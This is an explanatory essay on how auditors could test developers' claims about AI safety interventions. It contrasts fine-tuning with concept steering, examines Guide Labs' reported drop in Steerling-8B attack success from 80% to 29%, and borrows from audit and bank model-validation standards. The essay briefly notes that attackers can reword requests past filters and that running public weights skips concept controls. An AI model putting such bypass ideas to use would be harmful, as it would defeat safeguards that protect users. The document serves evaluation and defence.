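# What counts as auditable evidence that an AI safety intervention works as described

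## How fine-tuning and concept-level interventions change a model

A safety intervention is a change a developer makes to an AI model, or to the way it runs, to reduce a harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for making explosives. Regulators, customers and outside auditors usually hear about the change from the developer, often with an account of how it works, and they need evidence to decide whether that account is true. The available evidence depends a good deal on how the developer made the change. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples. A concept-level intervention changes the part of the model's internal state that supposedly represents a named concept, such as "weapons".

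### Weights, layers and activations

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it has to fill, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. A stack of layers turns the text into logits, each layer transforming the output of the one below.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine its calculations. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer while processing an input, so it changes with each prompt and token. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has about 8 billion weights, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers per token, according to the June version of its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

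Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which changes its activations. A concept-level intervention usually leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model is running.

### Fine-tuning

The developer starts with a trained model and a set of examples, each of which pairs a prompt with the answer the developer wants. In safety work many of these pair a dangerous request with a refusal. The training program runs an example through the model and records the probability that the model gives to each token of the wanted answer. From these it computes the loss, a single number for how far the model is from producing that answer:

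loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token), over the N tokens of the answer

The first word of the refusal adds 2.30 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.11 if the probability is 0.9.

Next the program computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

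new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The program repeats this with the next batch of examples until the developer stops it. Reinforcement learning uses a reward for the model's own answers instead of a wanted answer, but it also produces a new set of weights. Developers can use either method without knowing what a given weight does.

Fine-tuning leaves a detailed record. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the August revision of the Guide Labs report, describes the fine-tuning that taught Steerling-8B to follow instructions. The training used a public dataset, Dolci Instruct SFT, in batches of 256 examples. The learning rate rose from zero to 0.000025 over the first 50 steps and fell to a tenth of that over the last 10% of training. Only the final answer in each dialogue counted towards the main loss. An auditor with the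 data, the recipe and the weights from before and after would know nearly everything about what the developer did. However, subtracting the old weights from the new gives some 8 billion small differences, with no description of what any of them does.

### Finding a concept direction

An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in that space that is thought to represent one concept. The further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is assumed to be present. Developers have several ways of finding concept directions in a finished model.

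The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means. The developer collects texts about weapons and texts about other things, records the activations at one layer, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (2.2, 1.8) for the weapons texts and (1.0, 0.2) for the rest. The difference is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and dividing by 2 gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of detecting and steering concepts, also scales its directions to unit length.

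A probe is a small classifier trained on the same two groups. Training finds a list of numbers w such that σ(w·h) is close to 1 for the activations h of weapons texts and close to 0 for the others. Here w·h is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results), and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, describes using w itself as the concept direction.

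A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of the concept. It is a second, smaller network whose training task is to rebuild activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

f = ReLU(W_enc·h + b), and then ĥ = W_dec·f

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, f is the long sparse list, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Because so few entries of f are non-zero, the autoencoder has to learn patterns that recur across many texts. Each entry of f has its own column in W_dec, which is a direction. In EasySteer, the user searches for a concept, reads automatically written descriptions of the entries, chooses the one that fits best and takes its column. The idea that an entry stands for a single concept is a hypothesis, as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) notes.

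These methods can give different vectors. Even within one sparse autoencoder, AxBench uses the encoder's weights to detect a concept and the decoder's weights to steer with it, so "the weapons direction" can refer to two different lists of numbers. Researchers also haven't settled which method steers best. AxBench found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) responds that sparse autoencoders can outperform the baselines. A developer's statement that it "suppressed the weapons direction" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the method, the texts and the layer.

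Developers can also build the directions into the model. *Position* (2025) distinguishes sparse autoencoders, which learn their concepts during training, from concept bottleneck models, whose concepts the developer specifies beforehand. Steerling-8B is mainly a concept bottleneck model.

### Adding, suppressing and clamping

Steering means changing activations while the model runs, so as to push its output towards a concept or away from it. Take an activation h = (2, 1) and the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8) from above. The amount of the concept in h is the dot product:

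h·d = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

To suppress the concept, the developer removes exactly that amount of d from h:

h′ = h − (h·d)d = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Checking the result gives h′·d = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so nothing is left along the direction.

Adding changes the amount of the concept by a fixed strength. With strength 3, h becomes (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4), and the amount of the concept rises from 2 to 5. Clamping sets the amount to a chosen value, whatever it was before, so clamping to 3 gives (2.6, 1.8). Subtracting a fixed 2 would have removed the concept here, but an input that started with only 0.5 would end up at −1.5, which pushes it towards the opposite of the concept.

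The zero is easy to verify but proves rather little. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), this kind of projection removes everything about the concept that a linear test could recover, but it doesn't guarantee that the new activation is meaningful. In the example, the second number went from 1 to −0.6, and the later layers may never have received such an activation in training. The same paper reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, began producing nonsense after this treatment, and a model in that state would also produce fewer bomb recipes.

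The record of a concept-level intervention is short and consists of the direction, the layers, the strength and the rule for when it applies. The weights can stay identical, so comparing them before and after, which is informative for fine-tuning, may show no difference.

### Steerling-8B and its built-in concept layer

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026, after training it from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in blanks within a block of text instead of always writing the next word. The part that matters for an audit is the concept layer, a stage between the last ordinary layer and the output that rewrites the activation as a sum of concept directions. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the layer splits the activation h into three parts:

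h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts, which Guide Labs named before training. Each concept has its own direction, and for every token the model scores how strongly the concept is present, from 0 to 1. k is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its score. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model formed by itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. From a later stage of training onward, the sums for each token include only the 32 strongest labelled and the 128 strongest unlabelled concepts.

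An automated annotator labelled the training text in short passages. Each label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in the passage, but not where, so training uses the probability that at least one token expresses the concept. This is 1 minus the product of (1 − score) over the tokens, so two tokens with scores of 0.5 give 0.75. The loss penalises the gap between this probability and the label, and further terms train the unlabelled concepts to capture what the labelled ones miss. Guide Labs named the unlabelled concepts after training. For *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company listed the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most and looked for a theme. It found, among others, a concept for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

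From the concept layer to the output the path is linear. The logit of a token is the dot product of h with that token's own list of weights, so it divides exactly into a share for each concept plus a share for the residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the share of a single concept:

share = score × (concept direction · token weights)

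Suppose the weapons concept has a score of 0.5, and the dot product of its direction with the weights for "detonator" is 4. The concept then adds 2 to the logit of "detonator". Clamping the score to 0, with everything else held fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 2. An auditor could write down that number before running the test, which isn't possible with most ordinary models.

Part of the output does not come through the concept layer. By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concept layer accounts for 89% of the size of the contributions in the instruction-following version, and the residual accounts for the rest. That 89% includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share from concepts named in advance is smaller. The design that Ismail and colleagues published in December 2025 had no residual. Guide Labs kept one in the final model because a small test model trained without it did clearly worse.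 Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports, however, that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

The exact arithmetic also covers only part of the steering. In the August report, Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's direction to the activations from a chosen layer onwards, well before the concept layer. The change then passes through ordinary layers, where effects do not simply add up. To suppress a concept, the company subtracts the direction and also lowers the logits of the tokens that the direction promotes. It restricts that last step to those tokens because plain subtraction of a concept for publishing had raised the logits of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, describes a different kind of suppression, which removes a concept's entire contribution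 at the concept layer itself. An auditor who reads "we suppressed the concept" would have to find out which method the developer used.

### Why a named concept looks easier to audit

Nguyen also argues more generally for working with concepts, because a concept edit acts on variables that anyone with access can inspect. Fine-tuning, he says, modifies weights globally, so suppressing one behaviour can silently degrade others.

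Guide Labs' own fine-tuning run lends this some support. Madsen and colleagues wanted to keep labelled and unlabelled concepts separate, but their measure of the overlap between the two rose from 1.546 to 2.863. They say the reason is unclear, but hypothesize that concepts behave differently in dialogue than in the earlier training text. The complete fine-tuning recipe did not explain this increase, which they could detect only by measuring the concept layer.

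A concept-level intervention has a specified mechanism, so it seems to give an auditor more to check than fine-tuning does. The following sections test this intuition. The auditor can compare the vector, confirm the layer and strength, and check the predicted effect against the observed one. Guide Labs includes this last check in its definition of a faithful explanation, which requires the logit change implied by the explanation to match the actual change within a stated tolerance. The dataset and learning rate used in fine-tuning don't imply a prediction that an auditor could check in this way.

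Naming the mechanism behind a change in behaviour adds claims that need their own evidence. "The model now refuses more requests about weapons" describes behaviour. "It refuses more because we suppressed its weapons concept" adds that the suppressed direction represents weapons, which its label alone cannot establish, and that suppressing it caused the increase in refusals. Either added claim can be false even if the model does refuse more. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that harmful outputs fell from 80% to 29%, but that figure is for suppression combined with steering towards a refusal, so it doesn't show how much the suppression contributed.

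Steerling-8B's development shows that a labeled concept direction may not steer the model. Late in the main training run, Guide Labs tried steering with 72 randomly chosen concepts. Roughly one third never became active at any strength, which the company links to the less frequent concepts. The directions were labeled and part of the model's computation, but the model had never been trained with injected directions. Guide Labs then added four short training phases to teach it to respond to them. Compared with a version without those phases, the average score for expressing the target concept rose only from 1.208 to 1.244 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the score for text quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139.

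## Turning a developer's claim into statements an auditor can test

Suppose a developer announces, "We suppressed the weapons concept, so our assistant no longer helps people build bombs." The sentence combines claims about what the company did, how the assistant behaves, and whether the first caused the second. Financial auditors also deal with combined claims. The line "inventory: $4 million" in a company's accounts implies that the goods exist, that the company owns them, and that they are worth $4 million. Counting boxes in the warehouse shows that the goods exist, but not who owns them or what they are worth.

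### What counts as evidence in a financial audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard *AS 1105* defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an audit opinion, whether it supports or contradicts the company's claims. If a developer's model passes nine safety tests and fails a tenth, the failure is part of the evidence.

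The evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of a false statement is higher, and less corroboration where the evidence is better. But the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality. Suppose a developer scores its tests with a program that counts every answer beginning "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow. Testing 50,000 prompts instead of 500 would make the measured refusal rate more precise, but the program would still count those answers as refusals.

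Evidence is appropriate to the extent that it is relevant and reliable. Relevance is how closely the evidence relates to the statement under test. It depends partly on timing, so a test from before the latest model update is weaker evidence about the current model. It also depends on detail. If a quarter of the test prompts concern self-harm, an overall rate of 10% harmful answers could mean 40% on self-harm and none on anything else. Relevance also depends on the direction of the likely error, and the PCAOB distinguishes tests for overstatement from tests for understatement. Developers have a reason to overstate safety, so an auditor should start by rereading the answers that the developer counted as harmless.

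Reliability depends mostly on where the evidence comes from. A knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than one inside it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence passed on by someone else, and original documents are more reliable than copies. For an AI model, the original might be the full file of prompts and answers, and the copy might be a chart in a blog post.

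Auditors can still use what the company produces, but they have to test whether it is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the purpose. Completeness is easy to overlook. If a developer tests eight sets of prompts and hands over only the results for the best one, the data are accurate but misleading. The PCAOB also calls for more persuasive evidence when a company can influence a specialist's judgement, and a firm that a developer hires to attack its own model is in much the same position.

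### Inspection, observation and reperformance

The standard describes several ways of gathering evidence, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Inspection means examining records or a physical asset. For a concept-level intervention, an auditor could open the configuration file that the serving software loads and compare the direction, layers and strength with the developer's description. For fine-tuning, they could examine the training examples and the training log. How much this proves depends on where the files came from, since a copy the developer emails may differ from the one on the server.

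Observation means watching other people carry out a procedure. An auditor might sit with the developer's engineers while they send 200 dangerous requests to the model. The PCAOB warns that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may work differently when someone is watching. Even without ill intent, the engineers could also connect to a test server whose settings differ from the ones customers get.

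Reperformance means the auditor independently carries out a procedure that company staff originally performed. Here the auditor would load the weights, apply the intervention, send the prompts and score the answers. This is direct evidence, and for most questions about behaviour it is the best available. But an exact repetition also repeats any mistakes in the test's design. If the developer never tested harmless requests, rerunning the test won't reveal that the model now refuses them.

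Asking staff helps an auditor find where to look, but the PCAOB does not accept it as sufficient on its own. An engineer's assurance that "suppression is on in production" should therefore lead to an inspection or a test. Asking the model is no substitute either, because a model can write out plausible reasoning and still have reached its answer for entirely different internal reasons, as Guide Labs points out in the June version of its technical report.

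Auditors may deliberately test items that look suspicious or risky, but they cannot generalize the results to the whole population. Similarly, ten striking before-and-after examples can show that an intervention sometimes works, but not how often.

### Five assertions about a safety intervention

When managers present a set of accounts, they make explicit and implicit claims that auditors call "management's assertions". The PCAOB sorts these into five categories: existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. Auditors may use other categories if these are enough to identify the ways the accounts could be materially wrong.

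The accounting categories don't fit a language model very well, so the five assertions below adapt them to AI safety interventions. The PCAOB has neither issued nor endorsed this adaptation.

Presence means that the intervention is in the system people use. It corresponds most closely to existence in the accounting list. If an auditor finds a route to the model that bypasses the intervention, such as an older version of the app, the claim of presence is false for the people who use that route. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it is present wherever those weights run. A concept-level intervention is usually in the code that runs the model, so someone can switch it off without changing the weights.

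Effect means that behaviour changes in the stated direction and by roughly the stated amount. If a developer reports that harmful answers fell from 50% to 10%, and an auditor with fresh prompts of the same kind finds 35%, the claim is false as stated, even though the intervention reduces harmful answers.

Mechanism means that the change happens for the reason the developer gives. If suppressing a random direction produced an equally large fall, that would count heavily against the claimed mechanism, because the weapons concept would then have had no special role. Concept-level interventions and fine-tuning differ most on this assertion. A developer who credits a weapons concept has a mechanism to prove, unlike one who reports only that refusals went up after fine-tuning. But a confirmed mechanism gives some reason to expect the same effect on untested requests.

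Specificity means little else changes. The intervention is not specific if the assistant starts refusing questions about firework safety or military history, or if its writing gets noticeably worse. How much change counts as "little" is a matter of judgement, so the developer should set the threshold before running the test.

Persistence means that the effect lasts over time and holds when people try to get around it. A later update that brings back the old behaviour would refute a claim of persistence. Attackers can also refute one by rewording their requests. A single successful rewording is enough to refute "the model never helps with bombs", but to refute a claim that the model helps 5% of the time, an auditor has to measure the rate.

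These assertions can fail separately. A model that answers every message with "I cannot help with that" shows a perfect effect but no specificity. A model could also become safer through a side effect that its developer misunderstood, making the effect real but the stated mechanism wrong. An auditor should therefore judge each assertion on its own instead of giving one verdict on whether the intervention "works".

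### The claim that harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%

On 19 March 2026, Guide Labs reported that "concept control" had cut Steerling-8B's attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, from 80% to 29%. The company said this was a larger effect than that of fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples. The prompts came from WildGuard, a safety moderation dataset, and covered categories including weapons and explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation.

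If the drop of 51 percentage points holds up, the intervention prevented nearly two-thirds of the harmful answers without any further training, though more than one in four harmful prompts still succeeded. As Nguyen notes, the released Steerling-8B was a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most commercial assistants refuse many dangerous requests before anyone adds a further safeguard, so the March test doesn't show how much concept control would add to one of them.

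The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because Guide Labs fine-tuned a different model, LLaMA-8B. Its chart shows the base model without intervention, concept control, and LLaMA-8B after fine-tuning, but not LLaMA-8B before fine-tuning. If, hypothetically, fine-tuning took LLaMA-8B from 90% to 35%, Steerling-8B would still finish lower, at 29%, but fine-tuning would have produced the larger reduction, 55 points compared with 51.

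The two models may also differ substantially in ability. Guide Labs' June report lists scores of 65.4% for LLaMA3 8B and 46.4% for Steerling-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The March post does not identify the LLaMA version or describe the 10,000 examples, so readers can't tell how good the fine-tuning was. A fairer comparison would be to fine-tune Steerling-8B on those examples and test the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts. Guide Labs has since fine-tuned Steerling-8B to follow instructions, so this is feasible.

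### Removing a concept or copying a refusal

Concept control covers two different methods. In suppression, Guide Labs finds the concepts active while the model writes a harmful answer and suppresses them. In response steering, it records the pattern of concept activity for the sentence "I cannot help with that" and uses it to overwrite the activity that the harmful prompt produced. The company used response steering for its published example, in which the model first lists household materials for an explosive device and, after the intervention, declines to help.

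Response steering doesn't require anyone to know which concept caused the harmful answer. When it works, it shows that the concept layer can make the model refuse. This is a different mechanism from removing a harmful concept, so a developer who described it as "suppressing weapons" would be wrong even if every refusal were real.

The post is ambiguous about which method produced the 29% attack success rate. In the main text, Guide Labs attributes it to suppression and response steering combined, but the chart caption reads "Both concept steering approaches reduce attack success rates from 80% to 29%", which could mean that each method reached 29% alone. If suppression did, the evidence for the named concepts would be considerably better. The PCAOB requires auditors who find inconsistent evidence to do the work needed to resolve it, which here would mean running each method separately.

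Response steering could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Writing the refusal pattern over a request for a bread recipe would presumably produce a refusal, so much depends on when the system applies the pattern. Guide Labs describes overriding "any harmful prompt's activations" but does not explain how the system would recognise a harmful prompt. The test categories it lists are all harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored a perfect 0%.

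### What the company left out, and what it concedes

To be testable, the claim about the effect would have to read roughly: "With these concepts suppressed at this strength, the model gave harmful answers to 29% of N prompts, chosen in this way, according to this judge." The March post gives the 29% and the name of the dataset, but not the number of prompts, how they were sampled, or who or what judged the answers. Without the number of prompts, nobody can calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates that would fit the result. The post also gives no figures for refusals of harmless requests. Guide Labs' technical report, which followed in June, omits these details too. In more than a hundred pages on the model, it reports neither the fall from 80% to 29% nor any other attack success rate.

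The omissions are a little surprising, because the company has documented other tests much better. For the general steering test that Nguyen published three weeks before the safety result, the company used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, or 2,000 samples, and a Mistral language model as the judge. The average score for expressing the intended concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the average for text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. A reader can divide 1.371 by 1.633 and confirm the claim that steering kept 84% of the original quality. Auditors call this recalculation, and the March post contains almost nothing to recalculate. Guide Labs also printed the judge's full instructions for a similar steering test in the June report. Neither test can replace the missing details, because both measured how well the model takes up a concept, and the safety claim depends partly on removing one.

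In the March post, Guide Labs also describes tracing harmful answers to the specific training documents that shaped them. In the June report, the company makes a weaker claim, saying that its tracing method finds similar documents and does not establish causation. The software averages the model's internal state over a passage the model has written, converts the average into the format of an index of about 11 billion training passages, and returns the closest matches. In one example from the March post, the passages listed with a generated story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville include one about visiting an old farmer, which seems an unlikely source. An auditor could use such matches as leads, but they are not evidence that the model would have answered differently without those documents.

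To its credit, Guide Labs calls the safety test an initial evaluation and says that it has only begun to stress-test the method's reliability, so persistence is still an open question. It also says that effectiveness depends on the quality of the concepts. Because it has focused mainly on safety applications and less on broader capabilities, a reader should not assume that the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

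An outsider can address many of these gaps because Guide Labs released the base model's weights and accompanying code in February. Nobody could repeat the March test exactly without the prompts, the list of suppressed concepts, the intervention strengths and the judge. But an auditor could run a better test, with a fresh sample of harmful prompts, a matching set of harmless ones, and separate runs for no intervention, suppression alone, response steering alone, and both together.

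Public weights also weaken any claim that concept control is present when the model runs, since anyone who downloads the base model can run it without that control. Guide Labs also has its own product, a research preview named Clarity, which runs on Steerling-8B and lets users amplify concepts as well as suppress them. The March result comes from a test of the base model, so it is not evidence that people who use Clarity get the safer behaviour.

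| Assertion | Published material | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Weights and code for the base model; a company test of concept control | Outsiders can run the model and try to apply the method. Whether any product runs with the March intervention switched on is open. |
| Effect | Attack success rate of 80% without concept control and 29% with it | The company measured a large fall. Its size on other prompts is open, and so is the advantage over fine-tuning. |
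| Mechanism | One figure for suppression and response steering, with an ambiguous caption | Not settled. There is no clear separate result for removing harmful concepts. |
| Specificity | No results for harmless requests; 84% of text quality kept in a different test | Not settled. |
| Persistence | A statement that stress-testing has only begun | Not settled. |

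## What bank supervisors expect from the validation of a model

Banks have long used computer models to score loan applicants, price securities and estimate how much they could lose. Many managers who rely on the results could not explain the calculations, so banks have had to find other grounds for trusting a model, which they call model validation. Model validation is a useful precedent for AI safety claims because a validator has to judge a model that someone else built, sometimes without seeing its code.

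### Models that managers could not follow

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its bulletin for bank executives, *Model Validation* (2000), describes the internal logic of most models as very abstract. It reports that some decision makers had relied on wrong estimates or read too much into a model's results, which seriously harmed their banks' profits and reputation. Where a model was too abstract for non-specialists, the bank had to turn the results into reports that managers could use, without disguising the model's limitations.

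The OCC named three validation procedures: an independent review of the model's logic, a comparison with other models, and a comparison of the model's predictions with later events. For a model that predicts how many customers will repay their mortgages early when interest rates change, the OCC suggested checking the predictions against actual repayments every month. If the actual changes are consistently larger than the projected ones, the model has a systematic error, which a bank can discover without understanding the formula. In remarks at a workshop, the OCC described the goal as "the best available evidence that a model is good", along with continued monitoring for evidence that contradicts the model.

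The 2000 bulletin also warns about people who change a model to hide trouble. A modest change to the assumed volatility of interest rates can make a bank's exposure look smaller and conceal a breach of its risk limits. The OCC therefore wanted an independent party to approve every change to the code. The strength of a concept-level intervention is a similar setting. An engineer could halve it by editing one number, perhaps because customers had complained about refusals, and people outside the team might never notice.

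The precedent is weaker for language models because reviewing a model's logic carries over to them less easily than comparing outputs does. In 2000, somebody at the bank or the vendor could usually explain the theory behind a model, but nobody can give a comparable account of a language model with 8 billion weights.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the OCC issued broader guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. It traces model risk mainly to errors in the model and to the use of a sound model for a purpose its developers never intended. A safety intervention can fail in both ways. As an example of the second, a filter that works well on English requests about weapons may be useless against bad investment advice in Spanish.

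The two agencies wanted developers to try extreme inputs and find the conditions under which a model becomes unreliable. They noted that a single test is rarely enough. They also observed that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and may wrongly believe the risk is low because the results look favourable. An AI developer whose new safeguard has produced a good safety score has the same reason not to look further.

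Some banks did more validation than the agencies had intended. According to the OCC (2025), people took the advice to revalidate models at fixed intervals as a demand for a full validation every year, and even small, less complex banks carried one out.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas but puts more emphasis on matching the work to the risk. The amount of work depends on a model's materiality, which combines its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's business decisions) with its purpose. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. A more material model warrants broader and more rigorous oversight.

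By this reasoning, the amount of evidence a safety intervention needs depends on its use. A filter needs little evidence on a chatbot that gives branch opening hours, but far more if customers ask the chatbot how to invest their pensions.

### Effective challenge

Both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance rely on "effective challenge", in which objective experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. Under the 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, the challengers need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. The 2011 guidance listed the similar conditions of competence, incentives and influence.

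In AI safety, reviewers often lack independence, expertise or the power to force changes. A developer's own testers know the model well, but their colleagues built the intervention and their employer wants to sell it. Academics who test a model with public weights are independent and often expert, but they can't stop a release or make the developer withdraw a faulty filter. Firms that a developer hires have only the authority their contract gives them. An outsider who learns that experts reviewed an intervention should therefore ask what they objected to and what the developer did about each objection. A long review that produced no objections, or none that changed anything, would be a warning sign.

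The agencies now put less weight on separating a model's validators from its developers. In 2011 they wrote that greater separation gives validators stronger incentives to challenge the model. In 2026 they wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on organisational structure. This seems reasonable for banks, because examiners can inspect the work. Someone who sees only a published AI safety report can't judge rigour as easily, and separation is one of the few signs of it that they can check.

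### Conceptual soundness when there is no theory

SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the model's design makes sense. The validator assesses the main design choices, the assumptions, the selection of data and the tests that the developers ran. For a credit model, this might mean asking why a borrower's debts relative to income should predict default. This question is about the model as a whole, so it is separate from a lender's duty to give a refused borrower reasons.

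Economic theory can answer that question about debt, but no theory explains why a neural network has one weight of 0.013 and another of −0.2. The agencies accept that in such cases a validator may find it more practical to use alternatives "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to evaluate the theory.

The agencies don't define an interpretability measure, say how accurate one has to be, or say that one is sufficient. In their next sentence, they call for critical analysis of the quality and extent of the developer's evidence. A bank that accepts an interpretability result as evidence of sound design should therefore validate that result too.

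For a concept-level intervention, the validator would want to know how the developer found the direction, why the developer chose that layer and strength, and what evidence supports the label. Steerling-8B's exact logit predictions can't confirm the label, because they would be just as exact if the concept labelled "investment advice" covered something other than what the bank's compliance department means by that term.

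A developer who used fine-tuning can't offer a comparable explanation, but can use benchmarking. The validator could compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning, with a competitor's model, and with a crude filter such as a list of forbidden words. If the word list blocks as much bad advice without blocking more harmless answers, the training has added little. The validator can also read the training examples and might find, for example, that none concerns pensions.

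In SR 26-2, the agencies mention interpretability and benchmarking together without ranking them, so a developer gains no automatic advantage by naming the concept behind an intervention. It would be sensible to benchmark interventions with and without a named concept, because a technique with an appealing explanation can still perform worse than a simple alternative, as sparse autoencoders did in AxBench.

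### Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring

Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened in the real world. Suppose a credit model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default. The bank expects about 200 defaults. If 320 occur, the model has underestimated the risk. When deviations stay beyond the bank's own thresholds, the agencies say the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model.

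Safety interventions rarely get such a clear result. A borrower repays or doesn't, but no similar event shows that a chatbot's answer was unsuitable. Someone has to judge the answer, so the measured outcome depends partly on the instructions that person follows. Losses from bad advice may appear only years later, or never if the customer ignores it. The agencies count testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, so an attack success rate could qualify, but a test on prepared prompts doesn't establish how the model behaves with real customers.

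The agencies add that quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgement where a model's design relies on it. This applies well to concept-level interventions, because choosing a concept and setting its strength take considerable judgement. The results would count for or against those choices, but good results would not show that the named concept was responsible. Outcomes analysis also works for fine-tuning, because it does not require knowing how the developer changed the behaviour.

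Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or market conditions change. Concept-level interventions are particularly vulnerable to changes in the model itself. The developer finds a concept's direction using one set of weights. Further training changes the model's activations, so the old direction may no longer represent the concept even though the configuration file still lists it as active. Further training can also undo the effect of earlier fine-tuning. In both cases, a bank would have to repeat its tests after an update instead of relying on old results.

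The three parts of validation correspond fairly well to three of the five assertions: conceptual soundness to mechanism, outcomes analysis to effect, and monitoring to persistence. Specificity is easier to miss because validators measure performance against a model's objective, and a filter's objective may not cover the harmless questions it should leave alone. A validator has to add those questions. Presence is a matter of implementation, which the agencies covered more fully in 2011, when they called for controls and testing to ensure that a bank's systems run a model properly.

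### Models from a vendor

Banks buy many of their models, and a vendor may keep the code, data and method secret. The same principles still apply under SR 26-2. The agencies describe sound practice as understanding the product's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, then monitoring it and analysing its outcomes. If the vendor customises the product, the bank should also document and justify the adjustments.

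In 2000, the OCC said that vendor models need validation even if they have "met the market test". Banks that validated such models often found material errors in the processing. The OCC told banks to require information from vendors on how they had built and validated a model, but accepted that vendors would not reveal proprietary information.

A bank can't assess data it never sees, but it can test the product from outside, read the vendor's own validation report and restrict what the product does. These steps support a reasonable judgement about outcomes but reveal little about the mechanism. If the vendor won't show how it found a concept or what its filter changes, the bank should treat "concept filter" as a product name rather than an established description of how the product works.

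A bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can make access to test results a condition of buying. The agencies are working on broader guidance about outside suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gave the public more time in November to respond to the proposal.

### Generative AI is outside the US guidance

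None of this guidance applies to a US bank's chatbot. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the exclusion, a chatbot would fit the guidance poorly, since the agencies define a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates. The sentence about interpretability measures covers systems such as a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, and it applies to a language model only by analogy.

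The boundary could produce odd results. Suppose a vendor adds a separate classifier that scores each draft reply on how likely it is to be investment advice. SR 26-2 arguably covers that classifier, because it is non-generative AI that outputs a number. Suppressing a concept inside the chatbot would fall outside the guidance, even if it served the same purpose, because it is part of running a generative model.

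SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards, even for models within its scope, and the agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor management of model risk results in a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks with many complex models.

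Commentators disagree about the exclusion. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also in American Banker, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework and that existing expectations about risk management still apply. The agencies write in a footnote to SR 26-2 that a bank's own governance practices should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, which partly supports the second view but leaves the choice of tests to the bank.

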